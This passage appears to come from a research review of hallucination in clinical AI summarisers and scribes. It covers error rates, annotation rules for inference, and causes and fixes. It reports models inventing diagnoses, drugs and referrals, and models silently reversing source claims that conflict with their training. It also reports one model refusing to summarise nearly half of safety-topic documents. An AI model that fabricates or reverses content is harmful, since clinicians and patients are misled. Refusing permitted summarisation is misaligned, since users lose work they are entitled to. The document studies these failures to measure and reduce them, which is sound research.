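The most detailed count of errors comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations and a different prompt or procedure. Nearly all the consultations came from PriMock57, the dataset of acted appointments, and GPT-4 wrote nearly all the notes. The experiments produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences.

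Two doctors compared each sentence in the note with the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. The label therefore covers contradictions as well as additions. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. When they disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided.

The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47 per cent. Asgari and colleagues divided these into four types but did not sort them into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, so the last column of the table applies the contradiction-based definition to their types.

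| Type | Sentences | Example | Probable kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 (43%) | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody mentioned | Extrinsic |
| Negation | 56 (29%) | "No other significant symptoms", although the patient reported tiredness and feeling hot | Intrinsic |
| Contextual | 33 (17%) | Mould in the patient's home becomes mould at work | Either |
| Causality | 20 (10%) | Chest pain "possibly stress related", a link the doctor did not make | Extrinsic |

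If every negation was intrinsic and every fabrication and causal link was extrinsic, extrinsic errors made up between 53 and 71 per cent of the total, depending on how many of the contextual errors were extrinsic. Contextual errors are hard to classify because they join pieces of the conversation that don't belong together. The patient's workplace might also have mould, so that example does not contradict the transcript. But another note did contradict it by stating that a cough and shortness of breath had both started two weeks earlier, although the patient had been coughing for more than three weeks.

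The reviewers classed at least one unsupported denial as a fabrication rather than a negation. The note recorded no stiffness in the joints, although the conversation had covered only the neck.

The reviewers also labelled some statements they considered correct as hallucinations. One assessment described a chronic cough, "possibly exacerbated by smoking", in a patient with asthma. A reviewer labelled it a hallucination, with the comment "not explicitly mentioned but accurate". The same sentence is also listed as an example of assumed causality, so the types are not clearly separated.

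### Major and minor errors

The reviewers called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44 per cent) were major. The reviewers also marked 1,712 transcript sentences as omitted, and 286 of these omissions (17 per cent) were major.

A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be a major error, but most major errors were omissions. The headline rates obscure this because they have different denominators. The omission rate of 3.45 per cent is a share of all 49,590 transcript sentences, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain, whereas the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. Omitted sentences outnumbered hallucinated ones by nine to one, although a single omitted fact can take up several sentences of conversation.

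Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, at 21 per cent, followed by the assessment at 10.5 per cent. If these percentages are shares of all 191 hallucinations, they correspond to whole numbers of sentences, and about 40 of the 84 major hallucinations were in the plan, where other staff look for instructions.

Asgari and colleagues then estimated the clinical risk of the major errors with a method adapted from medical device certification. The method combines how often an error occurs with how much harm it could do, rated on a five-level scale from minor to catastrophic. On this scale, "major" has a different meaning and covers outcomes such as the death of one patient, and "catastrophic" means death or permanent incapacity for several.

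The likelihood half of this method needs more data than the experiments provide. Its lowest category is for errors that occur less than 1 per cent of the time, but each experiment had only 25 notes. If 11 per cent of a system's notes contained a major error, a sample of 25 would still have none about 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1 - 0.11)^{25} \approx 0.05$$

### How far the 1.47 per cent can be trusted

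The 1.47 per cent hallucination rate is an average over deliberately different procedures, so it does not describe any one scribe. One procedure produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another experiment, GPT-4 revised output already known to contain many errors, and in a third, clinicians wrote the notes. The 450 notes also cover far fewer conversations, because PriMock57 has only 57.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, and they used the experiments to improve its prompts. This gives them an interest in low error rates, although they published their failed experiments as well as the successful ones. They conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of human doctors. They take the human figure from an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note.

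In the researchers' own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more major hallucinations than those from one of the best GPT-4 procedures, but fewer omissions. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* rated AI scribes' notes consistently below clinicians', and that thoroughness was one of the weakest points. The low thoroughness ratings fit the pattern of omissions, but a quality rating does not measure how many statements are false.

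### Doctors checking notes of their own patients

Real appointments are harder to study than acted ones, but the doctor who was in the room can check the note. Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot in which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used a scribe during July and August 2024. The doctors reviewed 356 of its drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

The survey distinguished two kinds of false content, largely by origin. A "hallucination" was inaccurate information that nobody had discussed, and an "accidental inclusion" was real information from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed. Doctors reported hallucinations in 41 notes (11.5 per cent), accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3 per cent) and omissions in 64 (18 per cent). These percentages are shares of notes, so they can't be compared with shares of sentences.

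The two kinds of false content were nearly equally common. But some of the accidental inclusions were probably irrelevant rather than false, since the doctors' examples include a remark about a patient's ability to use a computer. One hallucinated instruction was for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Doctors rated nine of the hallucinations and five of the accidental inclusions 4 or 5 out of 5 for severity.

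This method has an advantage over reading transcripts, because doctors know about examinations they carried out in silence. It also doesn't count correct inferences as hallucinations, since a hallucination had to be inaccurate. But the doctors relied on memory and each note had only one reviewer, so they may have missed small changes to what a patient said.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* evaluated another scribe in outpatient clinics, and 47 per cent of the staff who answered a survey reported seeing hallucinations. These included drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. The figure is the share of respondents who had ever noticed a hallucination, so it cannot be used as an error rate.

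### Drugs considered and drugs given

Summaries of calls between doctors can easily present a possibility as something that happened. Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied 31 calls to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*. In each call, a doctor elsewhere was arranging to transfer a patient with a suspected STEMI, a heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen a blocked artery.

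Software transcribed the calls and GPT-4o summarised them. Two of seven resident doctors listened to each recording and scored the summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The average score for being free of hallucinations was 4.4, tied for the lowest of the eight.

Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and GPT-4o listed it as given. An ordinary listener would take "ready to give" to mean that the patient had not yet had the drug, so the error is intrinsic on that reading, although the phrase leaves open whether the patient received it later. Wrenn and colleagues note that a doctor can recheck a claim about vital signs against the readings, but that the summary offers no similar way to check whether the patient received a drug.

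Other unsupported statements were medically sensible. In one call, the doctors discussed a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state. GPT-4o added hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, which neither doctor had named. It also inferred whether patients' circulation was stable from their vital signs, or from descriptions of them as pale or sweating. The raters counted these inferences as hallucinations because the recording did not confirm them, though they did not call them inaccurate.

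Seven of the 31 summaries also inferred a time that nobody had stated, and two put events in the wrong order. The prompt asked for the number of minutes since the chest pain began, so GPT-4o had to work out an answer whenever the doctors did not give one.

The raters gave identical scores 62 per cent of the time, but the average weighted kappa was only 0.19. The rater who gave the lowest scores often complained about inferences. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies score fabrication and valid inference separately.

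### The strict rule

The raters in the transfer study counted anything the source does not state as an error, a rule that many researchers use. Piya and Beheshti (2026) set out this rule in full in *AgenticSum*. Their system uses a language model to find unsupported statements in clinical summaries and then rewrites them. The model may accept a statement only if the source makes it explicitly and unambiguously. It must reject anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge, however plausible.

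Piya and Beheshti call this entailment, but it is narrower than logical entailment. If a transcript gives a patient's temperature as 40°C, the patient has a fever by any usual definition. But "fever" still fails the rule, because inferring it from the temperature takes medical knowledge.

The strict rule is practical because annotators do not have to agree on what a typical doctor would conclude. It also catches summaries that are dangerously more certain than their source. In Piya and Beheshti's example, a patient with a mass in the head is waiting for a pathology result. The summary reports the result as a benign tumour, and the model correctly flags this.

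The same example shows that the checking can be too literal. The summary describes a "10-year-old male", and the model reports that the record gives neither age nor sex. The age is invented, perhaps from the ten days that the headaches had lasted, but the record refers to the patient as "he". The summary also treats the mass in the head and a possible swollen lymph node beside the throat as the same thing, a more serious error that the model does not list.

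Other researchers allow some medical knowledge. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) accepts unambiguous paraphrases but excludes clinical plausibility and speculative inference. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) goes a little further and accepts "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) for a heart rate of 120, but it rejects "hypertension" if the only evidence is that the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure.

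Abridge reaches the opposite conclusion in a similar case. A doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, and the note mentions diabetes. Abridge classes this as a reasonable inference. The HbA1c test makes the diabetes inference better supported than the hypertension one, but neither is certain, because doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and some blood pressure drugs to prevent migraine.

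### The case for accepting clinical inference

Augnito, a company that makes clinical documentation software, argues that the strict rule mistakes good notes for bad ones. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), its researchers sort the statements in a note into five tiers:

| Tier | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | The patient reports a headache, and the note lists a headache | Supported |
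| 2. Paraphrase or equivalent drug name | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper abdominal pain and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculative overreach | A family history of diabetes, when the patient reported no family history | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | An alcohol-related problem, when the patient denies drinking | Hallucinated |

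Tiers 4 and 5 look like extrinsic and intrinsic errors, but the example for tier 4 contradicts the patient, so it is really intrinsic.

The researchers used a language model to write notes from 100 anonymised transcripts and tested two versions of an automatic judge. The strict version rejected every claim that the transcript did not state directly, and put the average hallucination rate at 35.2 per cent. The second version accepted inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably make, and put the rate at 9.1 per cent. Human annotators put it at 10.4 per cent.

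This is good evidence that the rule can change the measured rate severalfold, but weaker evidence that the lenient rule is right, because the judge and the annotators could have similar averages while flagging different claims. The second judge also differed in more than how it treated inference, since it could look up medical terms and drug names and had to check each claim against facts from every part of the conversation.

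Some of the strict judge's mistakes did not involve inference. The paper lists ten claims about one patient that the strict judge rejected and the second judge accepted. Five are rewordings, such as "emesis" for vomiting, or lisinopril for Zestril, a brand of the same drug. A strict judge with a medical dictionary should accept all five, so 35.2 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of ruling out inference.

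### Testing the lenient rule on one patient

The paper prints that patient's transcript and note, so readers can check what the lenient rule allows. The patient has had burning stomach pain for three weeks, takes ibuprofen daily and thinks his father had ulcers. The doctor orders a breath test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, stops the ibuprofen and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach. The doctor tells the patient that they need to do some tests but never names a diagnosis.

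The note's assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease", without the "likely" that appears in the tier 3 example. The doctor did not make this diagnosis, yet the lenient judge accepts it, citing the patient's symptoms, ibuprofen use, family history and the order for the breath test. An ulcer is a reasonable suspicion, but the breath test can only detect the bacterium, and inflammation or acid reflux could cause the same pain.

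*Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts two other statements on thin evidence:

- **"Alert, in no acute distress."** The judge accepts this as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains no vital signs.
- **A possible referral to a stomach specialist.** The doctor never mentions one. The judge accepts it because guidelines recommend referral if treatment fails.

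The rule is also inconsistent about tests. It requires the judge to reject any test the conversation does not mention. Yet the paper criticises the strict judge for rejecting an HbA1c test in the plan of a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, arguing that guidelines support the test.

The printed note has other problems that the paper's list of claims omits. The patient says that the pain "sometimes" wakes him, but this becomes "frequently" in the note. He smoked for about fifteen years, which becomes "15 pack-year". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and he never said how much he smoked. The paper reports that both judges caught two clear hallucinations, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither appears in the printed note, so they are poor evidence that the lenient judge catches the errors that real notes contain.

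### Certainty and the doctor's own conclusions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar case. A patient has had chest pain for perhaps a year, and the doctor orders an electrocardiogram and probably a stress test. The note gives the diagnosis as "stable angina", chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. The paper counts this as an error because the doctor has not yet made a diagnosis and the tests are meant to find out whether the patient has angina. Augnito's judge, by contrast, treated an order for a test as evidence for the diagnosis.

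The second reading is more convincing because doctors order tests to rule out conditions as well as to confirm them. A test order therefore supports "possible angina" but not "angina".

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) checks claims against a clinician's reference summary and treats certainty as part of each claim. If the reference mentions a condition only as a possibility and the note states it as fact, the claim is labeled contradicted. Under this scheme, many inferred diagnoses would be intrinsic errors.

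Abridge's scheme classes an inference as reasonable only if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently draw the same conclusion from the transcript. If other interpretations are also plausible, the inference is questionable. The ulcer would probably be classed as questionable. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about such cases. It rates severity separately, so a questionable inference isn't necessarily dangerous.

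*ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for writing Thai clinical notes, limits inference according to the section of the note. Its rules allow a strong inference in the assessment if several pieces of evidence support it, including the doctor's discussion and plan. The summariser may not guess a patient's age, nationality or occupation.

These rules still treat an inferred diagnosis mainly as a claim about the patient, but a note also records what the doctor concluded and did. If a patient has an ulcer that the doctor has not diagnosed, writing "peptic ulcer disease" in the note is true of the patient but misreports the doctor's assessment. One doctor in the outpatient evaluation complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

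The problem is clearer when a summary explicitly attributes words to the doctor. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the summary states that the doctor emphasised the need to investigate a patient's eye problem further, although the doctor had said nothing of the kind. Clinical knowledge might show that further investigation was sensible, but not that the doctor recommended it.

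The choice of rule mostly affects the number of extrinsic errors. Recording a symptom as absent when the patient reported it is an error under both the strict and the lenient rule. Recording a diagnosis that the conversation suggests but never confirms is an error under the strict rule but acceptable under the lenient one, unless the annotators count overstated certainty as a contradiction. Two studies of the same notes could therefore agree on nearly every intrinsic error and still report very different total error counts.

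## Why do summarisers add what the source does not say?

Summarisers that learn from human-written summaries add unsupported details mainly because those summaries contain them. A journalist or doctor usually knows more than the source text says, and some of that knowledge goes into the summary. A system trained to imitate such summaries learns to add details without acquiring the knowledge behind them.

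### How training rewards unsupported details

During training, a summariser receives a source $S$ and predicts the reference summary one word at a time. Training adjusts the system to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicted those words:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, S)$$

Here $r_t$ is word number $t$ of the reference, and $p$ is the probability that the system assigned to it. The formula treats every word of the reference alike, whether or not the source supports it. Maynez and colleagues point out that this kind of training does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

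Imagine discharge instructions that tell patients how long to keep an arm in a sling, paired with hospital records that never give a duration:

1. One reference has "for the next 6 weeks". The system cannot find the number in the source.
2. If the system gave "6" a probability of 1 per cent, the loss for that word is 4.6. At 40 per cent, it would be only 0.9.
3. Over many examples, the system learns which durations doctors usually give after this wording.
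4. For a new patient, it writes "6 weeks" because that is the commonest answer, even if this patient's doctor advised four.

The BBC data gave systems many opportunities to learn this habit, since 76.9 per cent of the journalists' sentences had unsupported content. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that 35.9 per cent of the same 500 sentences had an extrinsic name or other entity, and 18.2 per cent had an extrinsic number or quantity. A system can rarely work out a missing name or number from the rest of an article, so it has to guess.

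The reference summaries are only part of the cause. The four systems trained on BBC summaries made far more intrinsic errors than the journalists who wrote those summaries, and imitation alone would not explain the difference.

### What doctors add to discharge instructions

Hegselmann and colleagues found the same mismatch in hospital data. Their two annotators marked 286 errors in 100 doctor-written summaries and 114 in 100 machine-written ones. An "error" here is any statement the source does not support, and most of the ones doctors wrote were probably true.

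| Label | Doctor-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 52 | 27 |
| Unsupported procedure | 19 | 4 |
| Unsupported medication | 34 | 10 |
| Unsupported time | 35 | 2 |
| Unsupported location | 29 | 12 |
| Unsupported number | 7 | 3 |
| Unsupported name | 18 | 5 |
| Unsupported word | 76 | 44 |
| Unsupported, other | 1 | 0 |
| **All unsupported** | **271** | **107** |
| Contradicted fact | 15 | 7 |
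| Incorrect medical fact | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **286** | **114** |

About 95 per cent of the doctors' errors and 94 per cent of the machines' were extrinsic, meaning the source neither supported nor contradicted them. The doctors and machines differed most in their errors about times, as one would expect if the doctors knew when an appointment was or how long a treatment should last.

The comparison exaggerates how much the doctors added, because the annotators did not check the rest of the record. The two sets also cover different patients, with only 20 in the machine-written set.

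The machine total combines five quite different set-ups. Llama 2, an open model fine-tuned on 100 of the doctors' summaries, made 2.60 errors per summary, close to the doctors' 2.86. GPT-4, given no examples, made 0.45, although its summaries were about two-thirds longer.

Scores based on word overlap reward imitation, as the training loss does. LED, an older network trained on 80,140 of the doctors' summaries, had a ROUGE-1 of 43.8 out of 100, while GPT-4, given no examples, had 38.3. But when the annotators rated consistency with the source from 1 to 5, a version of LED had a median of 3, the same as the doctors' summaries, and GPT-4 did significantly better.

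A longer source does not remove the mismatch. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) used the brief hospital course as the reference and all the earlier notes from the stay as the source. The notes averaged 703 sentences per patient, but software found only 60 per cent of the references' diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests in them and classed 59 per cent of the reference sentences as unsupported.

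That 59 per cent is probably too high, because the software also rejected sentences whose wording was too far from the notes. But some of the rejected sentences do show the problem. One said that staff had removed a chest tube "without complications", but the matching note recorded only that the tube was gone. The doctor presumably knew nothing had gone wrong. A system that learns from this sentence may write "without complications" about a patient who had complications.

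### Changing the examples changes the errors

If references cause extrinsic errors, cleaning the references should reduce those errors and leave intrinsic ones mostly unchanged. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this by removing or replacing the unsupported details in their 100 doctor-written summaries. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They also gave GPT-4 either five original or five cleaned summaries as examples in its prompt.

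Seethakantha and colleagues in effect ran the reverse experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a newer and smaller model that could already summarise from instructions, on clinicians' reference summaries. The table shows the errors in each set of summaries. Both studies used the same labels, and apparently the same 20 patients, but different annotators, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

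| Model and examples | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on original summaries | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on cleaned summaries | 27 | 4 | 31 |
| GPT-4, five original examples | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned examples | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, instructions only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on clinicians' references | 50 | 7 | 57 |

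Fine-tuning on clinicians' references nearly doubled Llama 3.1's errors, and the whole increase was in unsupported statements. Invented procedures rose from 2 to 11 and invented medications from 1 to 8. Cleaning the references reduced unsupported statements in Llama 2's summaries. The number of contradictions hardly changed in either study. These results are the best evidence that mismatched references cause extrinsic errors in particular.

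The size of the effect is less certain. The number of errors varied widely from one Llama 2 summary to the next, so chance could explain part of its improvement. For GPT-4, Hegselmann and colleagues call the difference marginal. Five examples probably cannot change much about how such a model writes.

The clinicians in the newer study also rated Llama 3.1's summaries as more fluent after fine-tuning (4.53 out of 5, up from 4.05) but less consistent with the source (3.03, down from 4.08). Fine-tuning had made the model's writing more like a doctor's in both respects.

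### Filling gaps in the source

Models that have never been exposed to a hospital's own reference summaries still add details, often where that type of document would normally have some. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to write discharge summaries from doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The prompt told both models not to include anything absent from the note.

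The reviewers used "inaccuracy" for a statement that the note contradicted and "hallucination" for a fabricated detail whose correct value was not in the note. These terms roughly correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Relevant omission | 50% | 47% |

GPT-4 made far fewer inaccuracies than its predecessor, but the drop in hallucinations was smaller. The reviewers listed 48 hallucinations by GPT-4, and in 15 of them it had filled in text that the hospital had redacted to protect patients' privacy. In one case, the redacted text was the diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the real diagnosis was migraine. A senior emergency doctor rated this the most dangerous of GPT-4's errors.

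Another 11 were outpatient appointments that nobody had arranged, such as follow-up with rheumatology and neurology. Seven were warnings about when to return to hospital, and nine were other advice about medication or follow-up. Most discharge summaries contain this kind of information, so asking for one encourages the model to supply it.

Redaction makes the study a harsh test, since a working hospital's notes do not have these blanks. Without those 15 cases, GPT-4 would have had 33 hallucinations instead of 48. Some of the return warnings may also have been in the redacted text, where the reviewers could not see them, but redaction does less to explain the invented appointments.

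Asgari and colleagues changed the prompts and procedures for their consultation notes, and two of their comparisons, each with 25 notes per version, are relevant to gap-filling. In the starting prompt, they told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and gave it a list of headings. In the revised prompt, they removed that warning, told GPT-4 to leave out any section without information and let it mark the status of a problem as "unknown". They also asked for all the important negative findings.

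Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, and major omissions from 24 to 10. Permission to leave things blank may have helped, but the starting prompt already allowed "not mentioned" as an answer, and too much else changed to isolate the cause. The fall in hallucinations is also weak evidence by itself. If both prompts were equally prone to error, five errors would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 more than a third of the time:

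$$2 \times \frac{\binom{5}{0} + \binom{5}{1}}{2^5} = \frac{12}{32} = 0.375$$

The other comparison showed a much larger effect. Asgari and colleagues added a step that broke the transcript into short, separate facts, and GPT-4 then wrote the note from those. Compared with the same starting prompt, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, minor ones from 5 to 29, and major omissions from 24 to 47.

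A likely reason is that a list of facts loses much of the conversation, including who said what and which remark answered which question. GPT-4 then had more gaps to fill from less text. The researchers judged the procedure too unreliable to be worth a safety assessment.

### When a model's own knowledge overrides the source

Besides adding to a source, a model can change what the source says because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) with 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair are identical except for a claim presented as the conclusion of a large study. One claim agrees with what models have learned, and the other conflicts with it.

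The researchers asked models to summarise each document and measured the gap between the two faithfulness rates:

$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful}_{\text{agreeing}} - \text{faithful}_{\text{conflicting}}$$

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note disagreeing with it. Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and was faithful to 66.7 per cent of the conflicting documents. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. For example, Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion.

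Much of the gap appeared in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to be helpful and avoid harm. One common method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the better of two answers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, this stage widened the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points.

It also made the errors harder to see. On safety-related topics, the share of Tulu 3's summaries that reversed the claim without any warning rose from 6.2 to 46.9 per cent. These reversals are intrinsic errors under the contradiction-based definition. On the same topics, Claude Sonnet reversed only 1.3 per cent of the claims but refused to summarise 46.6 per cent of the documents, though readers can at least see from a refusal that something is missing.

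Safety training explains only part of this. When Zahraei and colleagues trained their own model without safety examples, its gap on safety topics shrank by 7.5 points, but its overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2. The model became slightly less faithful on factual and mathematical claims, presumably because it relied more on what it already knew. Controversial questions with no settled answer produced almost no gap, which fits the idea that a model overrides a source only when it has learned a confident answer.

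None of these documents were patient records. The closest test used 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models misrepresented 37 to 46 per cent of the posts, mostly by softening the claims, while complete reversals almost disappeared.

An ordinary hospital record contains little that a model would have learned to reject, so I expect this pressure to cause few of the errors in discharge summaries. It could matter more when a patient reports something medically implausible or a doctor prescribes an unusual dose.

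Telling a model to be faithful does not reliably work. An explicit instruction improved faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models, but five of them got worse. One was Gemma 3. Without the instruction, its 12-billion-parameter version often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction forbade adding any opinion, which also ruled out these disclaimers, an honest way to disagree with the claim.

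Changing the training pairs worked better. When the researchers marked faithful summaries of conflicting documents as the preferred answers and repeated that stage of training, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

### Training on better and worse summaries

The simplest remedy for reference summaries that do not match their sources is to discard them, which is practical for news. According to Adams and colleagues, an earlier study removed references with unsupported names and still kept 99 per cent of the CNN and Daily Mail examples and 66 per cent of the BBC ones. Discarding mismatched references would leave very little hospital data, however. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) reports that almost every reference there has some unsupported content.

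Adams and colleagues therefore rewrote the references. They took sentences that the notes supported, used one model to corrupt them with plausible but wrong medical terms, and trained a second model to restore the originals using the notes. The second model then revised the unsupported sentences. In automatic and human evaluations, summarisers trained on the revised references were more faithful, informative and fluent than those trained on the original or filtered ones.

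Zhang and colleagues, who compiled the seven types of medical error described earlier, kept the references but changed what the system learned from them. For each source, *FAMESUMM* builds two sets of summaries:

- **Faithful summaries.** These are sentences copied from the source, and the reference if all its medical terms occur in the source.
- **Unfaithful summaries.** These are versions of the reference with a changed number, a swapped name or a new medical term. A reference that mentions medical terms missing from the source also goes here.

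The system represents each summary as a vector, a list of numbers, and training pulls the vectors of faithful summaries together and pushes unfaithful ones away. For two faithful summaries $i$ and $j$, the loss is:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_i, h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(h_i, h_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of summary $i$, $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The sum covers all the other summaries, both faithful and unfaithful. The loss is small when $i$ is much closer to $j$ than to the unfaithful ones.

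Three doctors judged the summaries from each of two datasets, and a summary counted as faithful if at least two of them agreed that it was. The number of faithful summaries rose from 71 to 76 out of 100 for health questions, and from 82 to 89 for Chinese consultations. When the researchers treated every reference as faithful, whatever terms it contained, the figure for health questions was 73 rather than 76. This is consistent with mismatched references causing errors, but a difference of three summaries is too small to confirm it.

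*FAMESUMM* has a second training objective that partly works against the first. It encourages the system to use the medical terms in the reference summary, including those missing from the source. Zhang and colleagues rely on the contrastive loss to discourage unsupported terms.

### Correcting a summary after writing it

Some methods let the model write a draft and then look for errors in it. Seethakantha and colleagues used two detectors. MedCAT, software that recognises medical terms, flags those in the summary that have no match in the source. The other is a language model instructed to mark unsupported, contradicted or medically incorrect passages. Llama 3.1 rewrote the flagged passages, and the cycle repeated until the detector found nothing or the number of rounds reached a fixed limit.

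The researchers also turned the drafts and revisions into training pairs, with the revision as the preferred answer. A model trained on these pairs no longer needs the detector when it writes.

| Method, all with Llama 3.1 | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision guided by MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
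| Revision guided by a language model | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on pairs from MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on pairs did better on the totals, but the methods removed different errors. Asking the model to reread the source and revise its draft fixed most of the contradictions, even without a detector, but it also added unsupported statements. This may be partly because the revision prompt included an instruction to add any important missing information.

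Training on pairs removed two-thirds of the unsupported statements but none of the contradictions. MedCAT checks for terms that are missing from the source, so it cannot flag a contradiction made entirely from the source's own terms. This does not fully explain the result, since revision guided by MedCAT left only one contradiction.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem either. GPT-5, prompted with instructions alone, made 36 errors, more than the much smaller Llama 3.1. However, the clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries as more relevant, so the summaries may have included more information and therefore had more room for error.

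Li and colleagues built a separate corrector, MEDAL, that can follow any medical summariser. They trained it on deliberately faulty summaries, which they made in three steps:

1. Software hides a word or phrase in a reference summary where errors are common, such as a medical term, a quantity or a negation.
2. A medical language model suggests replacements for the gap.
3. The researchers choose one of the less likely suggestions, which usually fits the sentence but is wrong.

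The corrector receives the source and a summary, checks the summary for errors, and writes a corrected version. In 40 per cent of the training examples, the summary is an unaltered reference, so the corrector also learns when to leave a summary unchanged.

MEDAL improved most of the automatic scores for health questions, radiology reports and consultations. Its decision step, which checks whether a summary needs correcting, seems to be essential. The full method raised one system's consistency score on health questions from 0.440 to 0.496, but without this step the score fell to 0.426, apparently because the corrector damaged good summaries.

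MEDAL treats the reference summary as the correct answer. If a radiologist's impression mentions an earlier scan that is absent from the findings, the corrector learns to keep that comparison or even restore it. The method is therefore better suited to fixing contradictions and garbled terms than to removing additions that summarisers learn from references.

An easier approach is to generate several summaries and keep the best. Maynez and colleagues used an entailment classifier to choose among the outputs of their four systems for summarising BBC articles. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9 per cent, for the best single system, to 31.5 per cent. The gain was limited because all four systems had learned from the same references, and often none of the candidates was faithful.

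### Turning extrinsic errors into intrinsic ones

Correcting an unsupported detail can produce a different error. Chen and colleagues designed a corrector for names and numbers that appear in summaries of BBC articles but not in the articles themselves. It replaces the unsupported name or number with others of the same type from the article, then uses a classifier to choose the best version. In a summary about Ban Ki-moon's re-election as head of the United Nations, it correctly replaced "2007" with "21 June 2011".

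The method changed 13.3 per cent of the summaries written by BART. Two experts judged 95 of these before and after the change:

| Judgment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

For roughly every four summaries that became faithful, another three acquired an intrinsic error. This happens because the corrector has to fill the gap even when the article does not contain the right answer. One summary said that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died at the age of 87. This was true, but the article did not give his age, so the corrector replaced it with 39, a number from elsewhere in the text. In another case, a system correctly inferred that police had arrested three fugitives. The article never used the word "three", and the corrector changed it to "two".

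Part of this trade-off depends on the definition of an intrinsic error. Chen and colleagues sort errors by origin, so any wrong word taken from the article is intrinsic. If intrinsic errors are instead those that contradict the article, Kohl's age would still be extrinsic unless something in the article ruled out 39. The change from "three" to "two" would be intrinsic under either definition.

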